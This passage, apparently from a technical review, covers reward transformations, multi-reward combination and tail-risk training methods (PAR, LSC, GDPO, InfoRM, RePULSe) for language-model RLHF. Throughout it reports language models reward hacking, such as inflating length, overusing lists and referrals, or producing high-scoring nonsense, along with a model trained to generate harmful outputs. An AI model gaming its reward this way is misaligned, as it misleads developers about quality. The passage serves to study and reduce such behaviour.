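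Adding a reward-model score to the pass-or-fail reward is the easiest remedy, but group standardisation can cancel the weight given to that score. The total reward is pass + λ·r, where r is the reward-model score. If all eight responses to a prompt pass, subtracting the group mean removes the pass term, and dividing by the standard deviation removes λ. The model then trains on the reward-model score at full strength, however small λ is, so setting λ = 0.01 to limit reward hacking gives no protection on these easy prompts.

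### Combining several rewards

The advantage of the log-sigmoid is clearest when a response must satisfy several requirements at once. In the earlier example with two properties, adding log-sigmoids at β = 1 favoured the balanced response by a factor of 1.8, because adding them amounts to multiplying the chances that the response is good on each property.

Multiplying the chances assumes that the two judgements are independent once the prompt and the response are fixed, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues state. If they aren't independent, the product can be too low or too high. Suppose half the annotators think a question about drug doses comes from a nurse and find the answer helpful and harmless, while the other half suspect self-harm and find it neither. The chance that an annotator approves of both properties is 50%, but the product is 25%. If instead half find the answer only helpful and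 the other half find it only harmless, the true chance is zero, but the product is still 25%. A related problem arises when two reward models measure nearly the same property, because the sum counts that property twice.

The preference for balance also weakens when rewards are far below the reference, where the log-sigmoid is almost linear. The sum favours a response with centred rewards of −5 and −5 over one with −2 and −8 by a factor of only 1.1.

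Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the method on helpfulness and harmlessness. Their baseline was a weighted sum of the raw rewards. They tried nine weights and reported the best. They counted a response as a win only if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both properties. The log-sigmoid sum beat the baseline with best-of-N sampling, for N up to 191, and with PPO. An increasing transformation cannot change which response best-of-N picks when there is only one reward, so the gain there must come from how the rewards were combined. The researchers also credit the combination for the gain in PPO runs that stayed close to the starting model, where there was little reward hacking. In runs that moved further from it, the baseline's win rate fell and the gap widened.

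They summed the transformed rewards without weights and used the reference scores to set priorities. A property with a low reference saturates sooner, so training then shifts to the other. They used the starting model's median score as the reference for both properties in best-of-N sampling and raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile for PPO. Transformations can also affect DPO when a developer uses several reward models to choose the winner of each pair, because summing the log-sigmoid rewards can produce a different winner from summing the raw rewards.

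Other ways of combining rewards have the same aim. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) uses a transformation from economics that prioritizes improving low scores over improving scores that are already satisfactory. *C-MORAL* (2026), a paper on molecule design, uses the geometric mean of several scores between 0 and 1. For PAR probabilities, the geometric mean ranks responses in the same order as the log-sigmoid sum, because its logarithm is the average of the log-sigmoids. *C-MORAL* also offers a smooth version of the minimum as an alternative, which focuses training almost entirely on the worst-scoring property.

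### Normalising each reward before adding

*MO-GRPO* (2025) found that when GRPO adds the rewards and then standardises the sum, the reward with the largest spread dominates. In *Two is better than one* (2026), one of two rewards contributed roughly ten times as much to the gradient as the other simply because of its units, and accuracy suffered.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) standardise each reward within the group, add the results, and then standardise the sums over the whole batch. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. Their method raised accuracy from 30.2% with GRPO to 32.8%, and correct formatting from 76% to 81%. When they used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format. So the advice to skip the division for a curved transformation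 doesn't extend to a sum of rewards in unrelated units.

Log-sigmoid rewards share a unit because each is the logarithm of a probability, and standardising them separately can defeat the purpose of adding them. The next table shows an invented group of responses that are all very helpful, though some are harmful. The last two columns give the advantages computed from the log-sigmoid rewards.

| Response | Helpfulness, z | Harmlessness, z | Add, then standardise | Standardise each, then add |
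|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 0.92 | −0.72 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| C | 8 | −2 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| D | 9 | −6 | −1.64 | −0.73 |

All four responses are very helpful, so adding the rewards before standardising ranks the responses almost entirely by harmlessness. Standardising each reward before adding restores the tiny differences in helpfulness to full weight. Training then discourages response A, which is both helpful and harmless, about as strongly as the harmful response D.

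*BalCapRL* (2026) argues for standardising each reward separately before adding them, because adding first gives the same advantage to any two responses with the same total, however that total is divided among the rewards. This is a good objection to adding raw rewards, but a sum of log-sigmoid rewards already distinguishes balanced from unbalanced responses, so separate standardisation would help less.

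Liu and colleagues found that changing the reward weights had little effect when one requirement was much easier than another. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters using one reward for correct mathematics answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Halving the weight on the length reward barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers had a larger effect. When the rewards were standardised separately, this change raised accuracy on AIME competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, but also raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%.

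## Checking for reward hacking at the high end

The reward can rise during training because answers improve or because the model is exploiting the reward model. To tell these apart, a developer needs a measure of quality that training does not optimise. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as the true quality of a response minus its reward-model score. Hacking shifts probability towards responses that score far above their quality. True quality is rarely observable, so an independent judge, either a person or another language model, has to estimate it.

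A developer can check a new transformation in five steps:

1. Before training, score a large sample of the starting model's responses with both the reward model and the judge.
2. At each checkpoint, record the raw reward, the judge's win rate against the starting model, the KL divergence and the average length.
3. Choose raw and transformed runs with the same KL divergence and plot histograms of their raw rewards.
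4. Count known shortcuts in both runs, and read the highest-scoring responses.
5. Compare the whole training curves as well as the final checkpoints.

### Running the check

Scores collected before training give a forecast. Let q be the judge's score for a response. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that ideal training on a reward f changes the average of q by

Cov(q, w), with w = exp(f(r)/β)/Z

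where the covariance is over the starting model's responses. As the KL coefficient β falls, the weight w concentrates on the responses that the reward model scores highest. If the judge dislikes those responses, the predicted change turns negative.

To apply this to the earlier example with five outputs, suppose the judge agrees with the reward model on every output except the suspicious one, which it scores at −2 instead of 8. The starting model's average quality is then 0.08. At the same KL divergence, the raw reward raises it to 0.32 and the log-sigmoid raises it to 0.76. The raw reward with β = 1 lowers it to −1.85. If the judge also gives the suspicious output an 8, the raw reward does better, averaging 1.41 against the log-sigmoid's 1.13. One set of scored samples is enough to compare any number of transformations. In the experiments of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, the estimates typically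 settled with fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt, though smaller values of β needed more. Like the earlier reweighting method, the forecast misses any exploit that doesn't appear in the samples.

The judge should have as little in common with the reward model as possible. A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons may prefer long answers for the same reason as the smaller one. A prompted language model avoids that problem but has its own biases, including a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. Showing it each pair in both orders reduces this effect.

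Reward histograms also need to be checked against the judge, because a high score might be deserved. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues sorted responses into 20 bins by their training reward and plotted the quartiles of a larger reward model's scores in each bin. If the larger model's scores stop rising from one bin to the next, further gains in training reward are probably no longer improving the responses.

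Reading the top-scoring responses can reveal failures that nobody thought to count. Fu and colleagues give two examples from raw-reward training. One model, asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, strung technical and cosmic words together into nonsense. Another, asked to compare the prices of a Caribbean holiday and a trip to Las Vegas, described beaches and resorts at length but never compared the prices.

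### Results at matched KL divergence

The 2024 study that introduced the log-sigmoid-centred transformation (LSC) still provides some of the best evidence because it compared runs at the same divergence, though its models are now several generations old. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model, PaLM-2-XXS, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They used half of each dataset to train a reward model, T5-base (220 million parameters), and the other half for PPO, which they ran for 20,000 steps at several values of β. On harmlessness, β ranged from 0.20 to 0.47 for the raw reward and from 0.03 to 0.29 for LSC.

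The team used two judges. The first was T5-XXL, a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. A response counted as a win if its T5-XXL score beat the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses for helpfulness, or the 95th for harmlessness. The team chose high thresholds to make differences between methods visible. The second judge, a medium-sized PaLM 2 model, compared each pair of responses eight times in each order, and the majority verdict decided the result.

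LSC did better with both judges at every level of divergence, and its histograms had fewer responses at both extremes. In the comparison by bins, T5-XXL's scores also kept up better with the training reward under LSC, most clearly among the highest-scoring responses. This is stronger evidence than the histograms, which use only the training reward.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues also counted how often the models used two shortcuts. Training on the raw helpfulness reward made the model format more answers as lists, and training on the raw harmlessness reward made it tell more users to consult a professional. Both shortcuts were much less common with LSC.

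The count of professional referrals probably favours LSC somewhat. The researchers found this shortcut by looking for common topics in the responses of a raw-reward model at a divergence of about 14, then searched for words such as "therapist", "doctor" and "lawyer". This method would have missed a habit peculiar to the LSC models. Looking for common topics in both sets of responses would make the comparison fairer. Some lists and referrals are good answers, so a developer should compare their frequency with the starting model's and ask the judge whether the extra ones help.

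### Preference as Reward against other methods

Fu and colleagues compared Preference as Reward (PAR) with seven other ways of reducing reward hacking. They trained Gemma2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, on about 33,000 examples from the UltraFeedback dataset. Every run used PPO with β = 0.005. The table shows results after one pass through the data. The language model DeepSeek-V3 judged the responses on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. MT-Bench consists of two-turn conversations scored out of 10.

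| Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate against the starting model, adjusted for length | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Running standardisation | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Two-sided clip | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| LSC | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |
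| WARM | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| Regularised reward model | 0.0% | 1,868 | 1.45 |

The last three methods change the reward model instead of transforming its scores. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, here five. ODIN trains separate outputs for length and quality and uses only the quality output, yet its answers were the longest of all. The regularised model adds a penalty to reward-model training.

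The 0.1% for the raw reward comes from a model that had already collapsed. Fu and colleagues tested ten checkpoints per run, and the win rate under the raw reward fell as training went on, so a developer watching the judge's results would have stopped earlier. They acknowledge that PAR has only a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main advantage is that it keeps the win rate high for longer, so the choice of checkpoint matters less. They also suggest stopping when the training reward levels off, because in their runs the win rate was still high at that point. This rule is easy to apply, but it needs occasional checks by a judge, since quality may fall even while the reward stays level.

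A second set of PPO runs used the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data and four starting models, with GPT-5-nano as the judge.

| Model | Raw reward | PAR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | win rate declined after about 10,000 steps | improved steadily |
| Gemma2-9B | hacking from about 1,500 steps, then a fall to zero | stable |
| Llama3.1-8B | hacking, then collapse by about 4,200 steps | stayed above 60% |
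| Qwen3-4B-Base | improved gradually | improved gradually |

Fu and colleagues suggest that Qwen was less sensitive because it had already been through reasoning training. They used the same learning rates for Qwen as for Llama, so slower updates do not explain the difference. However, the runs on the three larger models covered only a tenth of the dataset, or about 4,300 examples. Gemma2-2B trained on twice that many before its win rate began to fall, so Qwen might also have declined in a longer run.

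To check the judge, GPT-5-nano, two of the paper's authors rated 200 pairs of responses from the PAR run on Gemma2-2B. One preferred the trained model's response in 70.0% of pairs and the other in 71.5%, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5-nano. The two raters agreed with each other on 78% of pairs and with GPT-5-nano on about 75%. This check does not show how well GPT-5-nano detects hacked answers from a raw-reward run, where a judge is most likely to make mistakes.

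### How much of the gain comes from a stronger KL penalty

As explained in the previous section, the same β of 0.005 acts as a much stronger KL penalty under PAR and min-max scaling than under the raw reward or running standardisation. The two methods with the stronger effective penalty did best, and the other two collapsed.

Min-max scaling is the most informative case because, at any given moment, it amounts to raw-reward training with a larger β. It came within 4 percentage points of PAR. That difference could easily be due to chance, since each method had only one reported run and each win rate, measured on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Raising β also helped raw-reward training in the separate test described earlier, but the benchmark comparison doesn't include a raw-reward run with a well-chosen β. Without one, we can't tell how much of PAR's lead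 over the raw reward comes from the sigmoid's shape.

Longer training gives some evidence that the shape of the transformation matters. When Fu and colleagues continued for a second epoch, the win rates of min-max scaling and WARM declined, while PAR's remained high. PAR's effective penalty strengthens as scores rise, but min-max scaling's changes only when a response sets a record high or low. Raising β on a schedule during raw-reward training might imitate part of PAR's behaviour, but it would apply the same coefficient to every response, including the bad ones.

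The matched-KL results for LSC also suggest that a transformation can do more than strengthen the KL penalty. If that were its only effect, the raw and transformed runs of Wang, Nagpal and colleagues should have had the same win rate at the same divergence. Sweeping β for both the raw and PAR rewards would show whether PAR does more than strengthen the penalty. The raw-reward sweep would need to reach at least β = 0.3 to cover the effective penalties that PAR applies.

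### Why LSC did well in one study and poorly in the other

The two LSC results conflict less than they seem to. In the experiments of Fu and colleagues, LSC ended slightly below the starting model on AlpacaEval, but the raw reward ended at 0.1%. On MT-Bench, LSC scored above both the starting model and WARM. Fu and colleagues tested whether each method could prevent a decline at one value of β, whereas Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested whether LSC beat the raw reward at equal divergence. A method can beat the raw reward without preventing a decline.

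The most likely reason for the decline is the low KL coefficient, though nobody has tested this. Fu and colleagues used 0.005, a quarter of the lowest value that Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used for LSC on helpfulness. If 1/β is interpreted as the number of comparisons a response must win in a row, a response had to win 200 for Fu and colleagues and at most 49 for Wang, Nagpal and colleagues. If two responses have a 99% and a 95% chance of beating the reference, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of the first against the second by 7.5 with 49 comparisons and by about 3,800 with 200. The reward model's probabilities were already unreliable above 80%, so the larger factor would mostly amplify error.

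The high reference score and the critic's difficulty with very negative rewards may also have contributed, as may differences in the studies' data, reward models and policy models. One could separate two of these explanations by running LSC on Gemma2-2B with β between 0.02 and 0.14, once with the 85th percentile as the reference and once with an ordinary response.

### When a KL penalty cannot prevent hacking

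A stronger KL penalty does not reliably protect against every kind of reward error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward is the sum of true quality and a heavy-tailed error, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model, with no gain in quality. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than exp(−at) for every positive a.

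Their proof constructs such a model:

1. Pick a high threshold t.
2. Raise the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, for some constant c.
3. Scale down all other responses equally.

The average reward rises by roughly c or more, because a share c/t of responses now scores at least t. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·log(1/p), where p is the original chance of exceeding t. If the reward has a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

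Suppose p = 1/t³ and c = 10. With t = 1,000, the model gives responses above the threshold 1% of the time, and its average reward rises by 15 at a divergence of 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, it gives such responses once in 100,000 attempts, and the average still rises by 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003. Users would see almost no change in quality, since nearly all responses are as before. With the lighter tail p = exp(−t), the average rises by 10 and the divergence stays near 10 for both thresholds.

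With a heavy-tailed reward, the formula for the ideal solution π* also breaks down, because the average of exp(r/β) is infinite for every β. Training will not necessarily find one of these models. Kwa and colleagues stress that they are only one family of high-scoring models and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. With p = 1/t³, the starting model exceeds 1,000 once in a billion responses, so a run would have to reach such scores through a series of less extreme ones. Real responses also have limited length, so their scores have a maximum and the theorem applies only approximately, when that maximum is very large.

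A bounded reward blocks the construction. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, moving 1% of the probability can raise its average by at most 0.01. More generally, Pinsker's inequality limits the rise to √(KL/2), which is about 0.012 at a KL divergence of 0.0003. An upper bound alone is enough to stop rare high scores from dominating the average, so the log-sigmoid also blocks the construction. The bound works only if it applies to each response before averaging, as it does in PAR. Kwa and colleagues point out that taking the sigmoid of the average reward would not help, because a few very high scores could still raise that average as high as needed.

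A bounded reward does not correct wrong rankings. Suppose an honest answer has a centred reward of 4 and an exploit has 8. The sigmoid reduces the difference between them to 0.018, but at β = 0.005 the ideal solution still multiplies the odds of the exploit against the honest answer by 34. If a valid proof and a fabricated one get the same score, no transformation of that score can separate them. Bounding can also introduce an error when large values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that would learn to ignore the size of huge gains and losses if its developers clipped the reward.

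### Are reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores of the chat responses looked close to a bell curve, which is light-tailed. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify as light- or heavy-tailed.

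Sampling gives little information about very rare outputs, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would add about 0.02 to the average reward at a KL divergence of 13. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and later reward models may behave differently. Still, the evidence gives no reason to think that catastrophic Goodhart explains reward hacking in ordinary preference training.

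Light tails alone don't prevent hacking either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and true quality are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, lowering β improves quality without limit. But Gao and colleagues found that quality eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because errors depend on quality. For example, a reward model might misjudge middling answers and score all others correctly. Selecting for extreme scores could then return middling answers with large errors, however high the threshold. A transformation can reduce the reward for those answers, but someone still has to find the errors.

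### Reward errors and the choice of β

Let e be the reward model's score for a response minus its true score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed that the ideal solution for the reward model is the ideal solution for the true score with each response's probability multiplied by exp(e/β) and then rescaled. At β = 1, an error of 1 point multiplies a response's odds by 2.7 relative to a correctly scored one. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so a flawed reward model does much more harm when the KL penalty is weak.

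With a transformation f, the relevant error is f(score) − f(true score). The next table gives the factor exp(error/β) for two mistakes, using the coefficients that gave equal divergence in the five-output example.

| True score | Reward model's score | Raw reward, β = 4.26 | Sigmoid, β = 0.47 | Log-sigmoid, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| −2 | 2 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 7.4 |

In the first row, the reward model scores a good answer much too high, and both transformations remove most of the effect. In the second, it scores a bad answer as good, and both transformations make the error more harmful because they need a lower β to reach the same divergence. A team that adopts a curved transformation should therefore test the reward model's accuracy near the reference score, where the transformation makes errors matter more.

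Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that averaging n reward models shrinks the expected loss in proportion to 1/√n if the models are independent, bounded and correct on average. Halving the loss therefore takes four times as many models. The most familiar exploits violate the assumption that the models are correct on average. If every model scores long answers higher because the annotators preferred them, the average will too.

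### Improving the reward model instead

A better reward model can correct the ranking of responses, which an increasing transformation of the scores always preserves. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose InfoRM, which compresses each response into an internal representation and penalises information that does not help to predict preferences. They tested it with PPO on four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and used GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives InfoRM's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points, when InfoRM without a KL penalty was compared with an ordinary reward model with and without one.

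| Model | Helpfulness, opponent without KL penalty | Helpfulness, opponent with KL penalty | Harmlessness, opponent without KL penalty | Harmlessness, opponent with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | +45 | +55 | +56 | +7 |
| Mistral-7B | +67 | +61 | +59 | +5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +58 | +47 | +64 | −8 |
| Llama3-8B | +20 | +51 | +63 | −2 |

On harmlessness, adding a KL penalty to the ordinary reward model nearly closed the gap with InfoRM for two models and reversed it for the other two. InfoRM kept a large lead on helpfulness. Without the penalty, the baseline would have made InfoRM's harmlessness gains look far larger, which is another reason to include a tuned KL penalty in the baseline. InfoRM was compared only with ordinary reward models, ensembles and WARM, so these results don't show whether it is better than a reward transformation.

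Miao and colleagues also offer a way to monitor hacking during training. They measure how far each response lies from the starting model's responses in InfoRM's internal representation, allowing for the normal spread in each direction. A statistical test flags a response if the starting model would produce one at least that far away less than 1% of the time. Responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked were consistently much further away than normal ones. If the share of flagged responses rises, a team could spot hacking before the next full evaluation by a judge. But the pattern did not appear in an ordinary reward model, so a team would have to train InfoRM before using the test.

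Another approach is to build the reward from a small number of non-negative factors, in the hope that features such as length will no longer affect it. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* that this substantially reduces overoptimisation and makes it easier to see what a score is based on.

Fu and colleagues tested WARM in the same set-up as PAR, so their results are the best available comparison between improving the reward model and transforming its scores. WARM did much better than the raw reward but not as well as PAR, though PAR's stronger effective KL penalty may explain part of that difference too. A team can use both methods by applying a sigmoid to the scores of an averaged reward model.

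## Measuring and reducing the worst outputs

A reward transformation can raise average quality without reducing the frequency of the rarest and most harmful outputs. The reward histograms in the previous section include too few responses to show this, because a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses will usually be missing from a sample of a few thousand. Measuring the low tail requires much larger samples, and if failures are already rare, reducing them further may require a different training method.

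### Failure rate and conditional value at risk

The simplest measure is the failure rate, the share of responses whose reward falls below a threshold t. An alternative from finance is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward of the worst responses. If α is the share that counts as worst, such as 1%, and q_α is the reward that this share of responses falls below, then

CVaR_α = E[r | r ≤ q_α]

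To estimate it, a developer sorts the sampled rewards, keeps the lowest α of them and takes their mean.

The failure rate and CVaR can rank two models differently. Suppose two models have each given 10,000 responses. Model A's ten worst responses all score −5.1. Model B's worst response scores −9 and its next nine score −4.9. With a threshold of −5, A fails ten times as often as B. But the CVaR for the worst 0.1% is −5.1 for A and −5.3 for B, so B is worse by that measure. The failure rate doesn't measure how far below the threshold a response falls, and CVaR can average one terrible response with several tolerable ones. A developer can report both without generating or scoring more responses.

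### How many samples a test needs

If each response fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n responses is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so a test with no failures shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 50,000 samples with no failures, the rate could still be about 6 in 100,000, or 60 failures a day for a service that answers a million queries daily. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million samples with no failures.

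A handful of failures gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If a model fails five times in 50,000 responses, its estimated rate is 10 in 100,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 23. Comparing two models takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, a developer needs about 470,000 responses from each model.

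These figures assume independent responses. Zhao and colleagues tested each run of their smaller model on 10,000 prompts, with five responses to each. A model that fails on a prompt is more likely to fail on it again, so these 50,000 responses give less information about the failure rate than 50,000 independent ones would. In the extreme case, where some prompts always produce a failure and the rest never do, only the number of prompts matters, and a test with no failures is still compatible with a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000. For a fixed number of responses, using more prompts with one response each gives a more precise estimate of the overall failure rate.

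Zhao and colleagues averaged their results over several training runs and computed confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means resampling the measured values many times. They chose this method because failure rates near zero do not follow a bell curve. But if no run produces a failure, no resample will contain one, and the interval shrinks to zero even though the true failure rate may be higher. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound above zero in this case.

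CVaR needs just as much data. The researchers also measured it for the worst 0.01% of responses, which is only five of the 50,000 in each run.

### Setting the threshold

Zhao and colleagues chose their thresholds by reading outputs. For the smaller model, most rewards lay between −5 and 5, and most responses below −5 were egregiously bad, so they set the threshold at −5. This would miss some undesirable responses, but a higher threshold would also have caught many that were only nonsensical or irrelevant.

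A developer can estimate how much a threshold misses by reading a random sample of responses from several reward bands. The next table shows invented results for 50,000 responses.

| Reward | Responses | Harmful among those read | Estimated harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| below −5 | 20 | 18 of 20 | 18 |
| −5 to −3 | 400 | 10 of 100 | 40 |
| −3 to −1 | 5,000 | 1 of 100 | 50 |

A threshold of −5 catches only 18 of an estimated 108 harmful responses here, although 90% of the responses below it are harmful. The estimate for the highest band is very uncertain, because finding one harmful response in 100 is consistent with a true share from about 0.03% to 5%. Reading more responses would therefore help most in that band.

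A low score is also an imperfect measure of harm for other reasons. Raw rewards have an arbitrary offset on each prompt, so one threshold may flag every response to one prompt and none to another. If the same reward model is used for training and testing, as in these experiments, the failure rate can fall because the language model has learned to write harmful responses that score highly. A separate harm classifier or a human reader can catch this if they also check responses above the threshold.

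### Why a steeper penalty runs out of force

In the smaller-model experiments, each training step used 250 responses, five for each of 50 prompts. If one response in 10,000 is bad, a bad response appears about once in 40 steps. In the other 39 steps, the transformation has no bad response to act on, however steep it is at low scores. Four passes over the 20,000 training prompts produce 400,000 responses, of which about 40 are bad. If the failure rate were 1 in 100,000, about four would be bad.

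A steeper penalty makes each correction larger but also makes training noisier. If failures become 100 times rarer and the penalty 100 times larger, the average correction stays the same but the variance rises 100-fold. Many training programs also clip very large updates, and group standardisation limits the advantage of a single bad response, however large the penalty.

A simplified model shows how progress slows. Suppose a prompt has a fixed set of possible responses, each with its own adjustable logit, the number that determines its probability. Let p be the probability of a bad response and g the gap between the average reward and that response's reward. The policy gradient lowers the bad response's logit at a rate of p·g, because training samples the response with probability p. When p is small, this gives

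dp/dt ≈ −g·p², and so 1/p(t) ≈ 1/p(0) + g·t

Reducing a bad response's probability p from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 raises 1/p by 900. Reducing it further to 1 in 10,000 raises 1/p by another 9,000 and takes ten times as long. A penalty that makes g ten times larger speeds up both stages tenfold, but the second still takes ten times as long as the first. In real models, responses share parameters, so correcting one bad response also affects similar ones. A KL penalty eventually stops the decline in p. The same limit applies to the log-quantile reward, even though its ideal solution almost eliminates the lowest-ranked responses.

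One remedy is to train on prompts that are more likely to provoke failures. If 1% of the responses to such prompts are bad, a batch of 250 responses contains two or three bad ones on average. Zhao and colleagues mixed adversarial prompts with ordinary ones in their training data. But a model can also fail on ordinary prompts, and when those failures are rare, a developer needs a way to find them.

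### Sampling bad outputs deliberately

The method that Zhao and colleagues propose, RePULSe, trains a second model to produce low-reward responses, then lowers the probability of those responses under the main model, π. The second model, q, learns to imitate the distribution

π_low(y|x) = π(y|x) · exp(−k·r(x, y)) / Z_low(x)

where Z_low(x) makes the probabilities add to one. This distribution favours responses that have low rewards but that π is still fairly likely to give. Suppose π gives a response that scores −6 once in 10,000 times and otherwise gives responses that score 4. With k = 1, the bad response has a probability of 69% under π_low.

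Each training step works as follows:

1. Sample responses from q and score them.
2. Weight each response by π(y|x)·exp(−kr)/q(y|x), then rescale the weights so that they add to one. This corrects for differences between q and π_low.
3. Update q to bring it closer to π_low.
4. Sample responses from π and compute the ordinary policy gradient.
5. Update π in the direction

E_π[(r − b)·∇ log π] − λ · E_low[∇ log π]

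Here E_low is the average over π_low, estimated from the weighted samples, and λ sets the strength of the extra term. In the simplified model above, this term lowers the bad response's logit at a roughly constant rate as long as samples from q keep including that response. The response's probability then falls exponentially, so each tenfold reduction takes about the same time.

Training q minimises KL(π_low‖q), which penalises q for missing any kind of bad response. The researchers also tried a simpler training rule, but it had a feedback loop. If all the samples for a prompt were identical, the rule made that response even more likely.

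Another failed attempt applied reinforcement learning to the bad responses, with their own average reward as the baseline. This raised the probability of bad responses that scored above this average, and π quickly learned to produce them. The final method avoids this by lowering the probability of every response from q in proportion to its weight.

### The exponential penalty as a simplified form

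The exponential penalty, r − a·exp(−kr), follows from the same update if π supplies the bad responses itself. An average over π_low equals an average over π in which each response has the weight exp(−kr)/Z_low(x). The update therefore becomes

E_π[(r − (λ/Z_low(x))·exp(−kr) − b)·∇ log π]

This is an ordinary policy gradient with a transformed reward. Zhao and colleagues got their baseline by replacing λ/Z_low(x) with the constant a.

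Because of this replacement, the baseline is sensitive to each prompt's arbitrary offset, which Z_low(x) would cancel. A fixed a also stays the same as failures become rare, whereas Z_low(x) changes during training. Z_low(x) is the average of exp(−kr) over the model's current responses to the prompt, so it shrinks as responses improve, which makes the exact penalty stronger. In the example with scores of −6 and 4, Z_low(x) is 0.059, so the multiplier on exp(−kr) is 17 times λ.

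### Tests of RePULSe

In the smallest test, the probability of a bad completion could be calculated exactly. The language model DistilGPT2 completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. A completion counted as bad if it contained any of 19 listed tokens, mostly swear words. PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm, quickly made bad completions rarer but then improved little. With RePULSe, the probability of a bad completion kept falling and ended much lower, at almost the same average reward.

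These runs had no KL penalty, and the trained model began producing meaningless completions such as "member member". In further runs with a KL coefficient (β) of 10, RePULSe still gave a lower failure probability than the exponential penalty at a similar average return (reward minus the KL penalty).

With a KL penalty, the ideal solution, π*, has the highest possible return, but it gives some probability to every response that the starting model can give, including bad ones. A model that fails less often than π* must have a lower return, so the larger experiments compared how much return each method lost for a given failure rate.

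| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Reward model | DeBERTa-v3-large | Skywork-Reward-V2, 1 billion parameters |
| Maximum response length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| KL coefficient, β | 0.2 | 2 |
| Failure threshold | −5 | −7 |
| Responses per training step | 250 | 80 |
| Test responses per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Training runs per configuration | 10 | 5 |

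Every method had the same sampling budget. RePULSe used half of its samples for q, so it made two passes over the training prompts instead of four and updated the main model half as often. With the larger model, it still gave a better trade-off between return and failures than PPO, REINFORCE or the exponential penalty. With the smaller model, its advantage appeared only at low failure rates. Measuring the tail with CVaR led to similar conclusions. The advantage was larger when the methods made equal numbers of updates.

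A version that drew bad responses from π instead of a learned q did not match the full method's trade-off at low failure rates, which suggests that actively searching for failures was important.

The result depends on how close training is to convergence. Zhao and colleagues chose high KL coefficients so that training could nearly converge with little compute. At lower coefficients, RePULSe could beat baselines trained for the same number of passes, but it fell far short of baselines trained for twice as many. A team whose model is still improving quickly may therefore gain more from further ordinary training. The experiments also used small models and short responses. A better starting model might fail so rarely that q would have little to learn from.

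RePULSe also appeared to make the models somewhat more robust to adversarial attacks.

In principle, q could also help measure failures. If a failure has a probability of one in a million under π and one in ten under q, then 1,000 samples from q contain about 100 examples of it. Weighting each example by π(y|x)/q(y|x), or 1/100,000, and dividing the total by 1,000 recovers the rate of one in a million. For long responses these ratios can vary enormously, and the estimate omits any kind of failure that q never produces. q also learns to be harmful, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable version could do serious damage if someone stole or leaked it.

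### A milder threshold can work better

The fixed penalty did about as well as the exponential one in preliminary tests. It reduced the share of responses scoring below −5, the evaluation threshold, more with a milder training threshold of −3 than with one of −5. The paper's appendix prints these values as 3 and 5, but its main text gives the evaluation threshold as −5, so the appendix almost certainly omits the minus signs.

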